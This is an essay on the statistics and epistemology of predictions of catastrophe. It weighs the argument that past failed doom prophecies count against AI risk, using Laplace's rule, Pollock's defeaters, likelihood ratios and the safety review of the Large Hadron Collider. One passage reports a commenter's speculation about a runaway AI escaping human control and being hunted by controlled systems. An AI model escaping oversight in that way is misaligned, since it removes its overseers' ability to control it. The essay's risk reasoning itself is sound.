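Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting until they are more certain, but then they miss more disasters. American tornado forecasters have done this in recent years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and short notice led to about equally many deaths, so they doubted that trading one for the other would save lives. In one case that Roulston and Smith modelled, the best probability threshold for a warning rose from 1 percent to 30 percent once they allowed for people's impatience with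 false alarms, and using the higher threshold cut the expected cost by more than half. But forecasters could often predict the event in that case with confidence. When confident forecasts were rare and people were very impatient, raising the threshold cut the expected cost by less than 5 percent.

Forecasters can also state the probability and let people decide. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* describes experiments in which forecasts that gave probabilities persuaded more people to take precautions than flat recommendations did, because false certainty made the recommendations more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. The boy in Spartz's *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (2022) gives a probability, and the villagers still call him an alarmist, although a few days without a wolf hardly count against a 5 percent estimate. Roulston and Smith's threshold for acting to save three sheep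 is 10 percent, so the villagers could reasonably stay in bed at 5 percent, but they should get up if the wolf might also kill the boy.

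## What a successful rebuttal has to show

People who want to refute the track-record argument often look for a prediction of catastrophe that came true, but one such prediction is not enough. It would falsify the usual premise, that these predictions have always been wrong, and a deductive argument gives its conclusion no support once a premise fails. But the track-record argument is inductive, so the sceptic can replace "always" with "almost always" and reach nearly the same conclusion.

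Suppose that one of the 200 predictions used earlier to illustrate Laplace's rule had come true. The rule would then give the next prediction a chance of

(1 + 1)/(200 + 2) = 2/202, or about 1 percent,

instead of 1/202, or 0.5 percent. To reach 10 percent in this way, a critic would have to find about 19 correct predictions among the 200.

A counterexample does much more damage to a sceptic who thinks that such predictions can never come true. Haldane's prior starts with a 50 percent chance that they always fail, and after 200 failures it gives the next prediction a chance of about 1 in 41,000. A single success rules out the possibility that they always fail and raises the chance to 1 in 101, about 400 times higher. But critics can't cite a correct prediction of extinction, since nobody would be left to cite it, and the examples they do cite, such as the ozone layer, concern lesser harms.

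### Undercutting and rebutting

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock describes two ways new information can defeat an argument whose premises are still true. One is a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the conclusion is false. For example, someone who has seen many swans, all white, has a reason to believe that all swans are white. If an ornithologist then tells her that some are not, she has a rebutting defeater for that belief.

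Next, a reliable friend called Simon tells her that Herbert is incompetent. This gives her no reason to think that all swans are white, because an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. But she can no longer rely on Herbert's word, so she should go back to what she believed before she met him. Simon's testimony is an undercutting defeater, a reason to think that the evidence does not support the conclusion drawn from it.

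A critic who finds a prediction of doom that came true contradicts a premise of the track-record argument. This is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls undermining, and it is different from undercutting or rebutting the argument. A critic who shows that most of the failed predictions copied one another undercuts the argument. The predictions still failed, but they are weaker evidence than they seemed. To rebut the argument's conclusion, a critic needs evidence that AI is dangerous.

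Undercutting the record removes a reason for confidence but adds no evidence about AI, so it can't show that a disaster is likely. Before she saw any record, the person in the earlier example thought that about one prediction of doom in a thousand comes true. The 200 failures lowered her estimate from 0.1 to 0.083 percent. If a critic convinces her that the record is worthless, she should return to 0.1 percent, which gives little reason for alarm. Someone who began with Laplace's uniform prior would return to 50 percent, but only because that prior gives every unexamined prediction an even chance of coming true.

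### Max TK's seven replies

*Memetic Judo #1* answers the track-record argument with seven replies. The table classifies them by Pollock's distinction and shows which ones overlap.

| Reply | Effect | Overlaps with |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable heuristic: trends such as the growth in horse numbers often end | Undercuts, weakly | Volatile times |
| Survivorship bias: humanity can go extinct only once | Undercuts, for extinction only | None |
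| Volatile times: the world now changes very fast | Undercuts | Unreliable heuristic, blast radius |
| Blast radius: technology keeps getting more destructive | Rebuts, weakly | Volatile times |
| Supporting evidence: readers should examine the case for concern | Neither | Leading researchers |
| Leading researchers are worried | Rebuts, by testimony | Supporting evidence, expert-backed warnings |
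| Expert-backed warnings have a good record | Undercuts, and rebuts if experts back this warning | Leading researchers |

The replies about unreliable heuristics and volatile times both object that the process behind the record may have changed. The volatile times reply is more useful because it gives a reason for the change.

Survivorship bias is a separate but limited objection, because it doesn't apply to predictions of famine or war, and humanity's survival is probably still some evidence of safety. Max TK adds that a prediction of extinction can be correct only once. As with nuclear war, there is only one history to observe, which is a reason to be uncertain rather than to expect the worst.

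Connor Leahy's blast radius argument is the first of the seven to address the danger itself. If it succeeds, some technology will eventually be able to destroy everything. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that the technology will be AI, that it will come soon, or that anyone will let it cause that destruction.

In the reply headed "Supporting Evidence & Responsibility", Max TK offers no evidence. He or she accepts the record of failed predictions as a reasonable basis for a first hypothesis and asks readers to test that hypothesis against the concrete arguments about AI. This reply is the most important of the seven, because whether anyone can rebut the sceptic's conclusion depends on the result of that test.

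The reply about leading researchers resembles Herbert's testimony about swans. It gives an outsider some reason to believe in the danger, but a critic can question the experts' competence or motives, the kind of doubt Simon raised, or cite other experts who disagree. Will Petillo's reply about expert-backed warnings depends on this one, because the record of such warnings bears on AI only if many of the relevant experts also support the warning about AI.

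The seven replies therefore make roughly four separate points, on changed conditions, survivorship, expert opinion and the evidence about AI. One of the post's readers suggested a simpler answer for people who associate "prophet" with religion. Warnings about technology rest on evidence that anyone can examine, and forecasters usually admit uncertainty and revise their forecasts when they learn more. This weakens the comparison with religious prophecy, but it doesn't distinguish warnings about AI from other secular warnings, such as Ehrlich's.

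### Whether more objections are better

Max TK advises critics to list as many weaknesses as they can, "the more, the better". A formula from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, helps to test this advice. They point out that a scientific report on a risk gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

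P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The formula also works for the track-record argument. Suppose a reader would put the risk at 0.5 percent if the record is good evidence and at 5 percent if it is worthless. She hears one objection and thinks it has an even chance of showing that the record is worthless. Her estimate should be

0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 5% = 2.75%.

If she hears three unrelated objections, each with an even chance of succeeding, the chance that the record survives them all is one in eight. Her estimate rises to

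0.125 × 0.5% + 0.875 × 5% ≈ 4.4%.

If the three objections are versions of one, her estimate stays at 2.75 percent. No number of good objections to the record could raise it above 5 percent, because that is what she would estimate without the record.

Max TK's advice is therefore sound for independent objections, though each one adds less than the one before. Weak or repeated points add almost nothing, and sceptics can answer a weak one, such as the example of the horses, and leave readers thinking they have answered everything.

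The post's conclusion, which Petillo wrote and Max TK adopted, is that people should assume "by default" that the danger from AI is real and that only an active global effort will avert it. Three of the seven replies can't support this, because they only undercut, and a fourth only asks readers to look at the evidence. The blast radius argument does not show that the dangerous technology will be AI, and the worry of a few leading researchers is weak testimony. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on Petillo's list. He counts three of four expert-backed warnings as real, for which Laplace's rule gives

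(3 + 1)/(4 + 2) ≈ 67 percent.

But if he had included two expert-backed failures that he left out, the warning that national intelligence would decline and the swine flu alarm of 1976, the figure would be

(3 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 50 percent.

A result that changes this much when someone remembers two more cases is too fragile to support a presumption. The result also concerns whether there was a serious danger of some kind, and most of the six warnings were not about human extinction. Petillo's conclusion is reasonable if it means only that the warning deserves a proper investigation, which requires only a probability high enough to make investigating worthwhile.

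### Combining the record with specific evidence

A sceptic can start from the record and still update on evidence about AI. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/202, or about 0.5 percent, which is odds of 1 to 201. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises the odds to 5 to 201, a probability of about 2.4 percent, and evidence with a ratio of 20 raises them to 20 to 201, or about 9 percent. The table compares these figures with those for someone who finds the record less convincing and starts from 5 percent.

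| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Starting from 0.5% | Starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 21% |
| 20 | 9% | 51% |
| 200 | 50% | 91% |

Critics make the most progress when they both weaken the argument from past failed predictions and offer evidence about AI. Weakening the argument raises the starting probability of doom, and the evidence about AI then multiplies the odds. With a likelihood ratio of 20, the lower of the two starting probabilities becomes a small risk, while the higher becomes an even chance.

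Specific evidence can also favour the sceptic. One commenter on *Memetic Judo #1* suggested that a runaway AI might need more computing power than the world will have for decades, and that AI systems under human control could hunt down any that escaped. If someone found evidence for these claims that was twice as likely if the danger is not real as if it is, the probability that the danger is real would fall from 0.5 percent to about 0.25 percent. Such arguments are worth considering whether or not past predictions of doom were false.

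Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only when the pieces of evidence are independent. If three researchers each publish a warning that has a ratio of 5 on its own, multiplying gives 125, which would raise a probability of 0.5 percent to 39 percent. But if all three rely on the same experiment, a reader who has seen the first warning should expect the other two whether or not the danger is real. The combined ratio is then still 5, and the probability rises only to 2.5 percent.

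Partly dependent evidence falls in between. The weight of the second item depends on how much more probable it is if the danger is real than if it is not, given the first item. If the second researcher repeated the experiment, and her result, given the first, was twice as probable if the danger is real, the combined ratio would be 10 and the probability about 4.7 percent. Sceptics make the corresponding mistake when they count several prophecies based on the same calculation as separate failures.

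Max TK names three eminent researchers who are worried, but this is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio not far above one. In a field with many thousands of researchers, a few eminent ones would probably be worried whether or not the danger was real. The share of experts who are worried is better evidence. Suppose a randomly chosen expert has a 60 percent chance of being worried if the danger is real and a 30 percent chance if it is not. Finding that one such expert is worried then has a likelihood ratio of 2. We can't multiply the ratios for a hundred worried experts to get 2¹⁰⁰, because experts read the same papers and talk to each other, so their opinions are not independent.

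How much expert opinion adds also depends on what the reader already knows. Someone who can't follow the research can use it as a substitute for the evidence. Someone who has studied the research counts the same evidence twice if she treats the experts' opinion as separate evidence. Their opinion should still change her view a little, because they may have noticed something she missed.

Experts also disagree about AI. Pollock imagines a person in a windowless room who hears from Jones that it is raining and from Smith, who is equally reliable, that it is not. He thinks she should form no belief about the weather. That is sensible when two reports cancel out, but disagreement among experts can still be informative. When a fear is baseless, the relevant experts often agree that it is, as physicists did about the Large Hadron Collider. Lasting disagreement is therefore somewhat more likely if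 the danger is real, though it also occurs when the evidence is poor.

### The safety review of the Large Hadron Collider

The fear that the collider would destroy the earth shows why a record of failed prophecies is not enough to settle a warning of this kind. Suppose a record of 200 failures had put the chance of destruction at 0.5 percent. About 6.5 billion people were alive at the time, so the expected loss would still have been more than 30 million lives, which is too many to risk for a physics experiment.

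The physicists began with a different and much better record, the history of cosmic-ray collisions. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of the collider's collisions have struck the earth since it formed. They expected about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of the two main detectors over its lifetime. Cosmic rays had therefore already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC experimental programmes on the earth, and a billion on the sun.

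This is the event version of the track-record argument, with trials that closely resemble the new case. But Ellis and colleagues admitted one significant difference. A cosmic ray hits a target that is almost at rest, so anything the collision creates keeps moving very fast and might fly straight through the earth. The collider's two beams meet head-on, so a new particle could be slow enough to stay in the earth. The earth's survival therefore might not show that a black hole made by the collider would be harmless, though this difference gave no reason to think the collider would make one.

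The physicists therefore had to examine the danger itself. Einstein's theory of gravity implies that the collider could not make black holes. Some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space allow tiny ones, but these should evaporate at once by emitting Hawking radiation. Nearly all physicists expected this radiation to exist, but no experiment had detected it directly.

In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano assumed that the reassuring theory was wrong and that the black holes would last, then considered what would happen in each case.

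If the black holes had an electric charge, the earth and the sun would stop even fast ones. Cosmic rays would then have left many of them in both bodies long ago, so the survival of the earth and the sun would show that they were harmless. Black holes without a charge are harder to rule out, because fast ones could escape. They are also an odd possibility, since a black hole would lose its charge through much the same physics that produces Hawking radiation. Giddings and Mangano nevertheless supposed that black holes lose their charge but don't emit Hawking radiation.

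How fast an uncharged black hole would grow depends on the distance over which the extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), the black hole would grow too slowly to do much harm within the natural lifetime of the solar system. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes. But astronomers can see such stars that are at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one argument applies at every distance. Where the physics was uncertain, Giddings and Mangano assumed the worst case, with the fastest growth in the earth and the slowest in the stars.

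The review also considered strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touch into more of the same. The evidence came from an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State. Its measurements fitted a model in which collisions act like a furnace. Ellis and colleagues compared making a strangelet in such a collision to making an ice cube in a furnace, and a hotter machine would be even less likely to produce one. They noted that the new collider could test the model within its first thousand collisions of heavy nuclei. According to CERN's *The safety of the LHC*, an analysis in 2011 confirmed the main assumptions.

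Safety arguments can contain mistakes, and those for RHIC did. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study by Eric Johnson, recounts that one team of physicists calculated that, under one set of assumptions, the chance of catastrophe was below 1 in 5,000, and called this "a comfortable margin of error". After the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out problems, the team revised the limit to 1 in 50,000 and stopped saying what risk was acceptable. Kent argued in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarmingly high when the subject is global catastrophe. He recommended having a second team attack the case for safety.

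Ord and colleagues developed this worry with their formula. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. The true risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Another RHIC safety paper took about 30 steps to reach an estimate of less than two in a billion a year. With a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3 percent.

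They thought the new review was better because its arguments backed each other up. If the theory of evaporation failed, the argument about electric charge would still apply, and if that failed too, the argument from white dwarfs would remain. They still did not want the review to settle the question. In their illustration, even if only one such review in 10,000 contained a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below 0.15 percent to keep expected deaths below 1,000. The 0.5 percent from the record of failed prophecies would have been too high, even if used only for the case where the review was wrong. However, the limit of 1,000 was only an example, and they accepted that independent checks could reduce the chance of an error.

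Five scientists from CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, a body of outside advisers, examined the review, and the full committee endorsed it. The committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* noted that the argument from white dwarfs would need more work before anyone applied it to much more powerful colliders. CERN also published statements of support from several Nobel laureates. These endorsements made an unnoticed mistake less likely, but most of them concerned the same two papers, so they were not separate evidence about black holes.

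The collider's safe operation since then is consistent with the review, but it would have been almost as likely if the risk had been one in 1,000. The evidence that justified switching it on came from old stars and earlier experiments. There is no comparable natural test of very capable AI, so neither side of the dispute over AI yet has evidence as decisive.

### What a defender can fairly demand

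A defender of the track-record argument can fairly ask for a coherent account of how the disaster would happen. In February 2010 the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), Germany's constitutional court, applied this standard to a woman who feared that the collider would destroy the earth in less than five years. She wanted the German government to press for a limit on the collider's energy until experiments had refuted the warnings. The court declined to hear her complaint. According to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), it found that she could not explain coherently how the catastrophe would happen.

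Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that a state can't be obliged to disprove every warning. Without a minimum standard, officials could not tell relevant warnings from merely hypothetical ones. But the court also held that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a scientific project might cause an apocalyptic disaster, current science must be able to rule it out for practical purposes. So once somebody has described a plausible mechanism, the people running the project have to answer it, and they can't do that by listing past predictions of doom that failed.

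Ord and colleagues give another reason to insist on a mechanism. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. But without a mechanism in mind, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out.

The defender can also ask for evidence in proportion to the claim. Raising an estimate of the risk from 0.5 percent to 10 percent takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 22, and raising it to 90 percent takes a ratio of about 1,800. A commenter on *Memetic Judo #1* was right to ask how people who put the risk above 90 percent could know this. But these demands are only as justified as the starting figure. If critics have weakened the evidence from the record so much that 5 percent is a better starting point, the ratios fall to about 2 and 171.

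Finally, a defender can ask people who warn of a catastrophe to show that they have not counted the same evidence several times, and to name a result that would lower their estimate. The physicists' case for safety would have passed a similar test, because it would have been seriously weakened if astronomers had found no old white dwarfs or neutron stars. Someone who warns about AI should likewise describe an experiment and say, before anyone runs it, what result would be reassuring.
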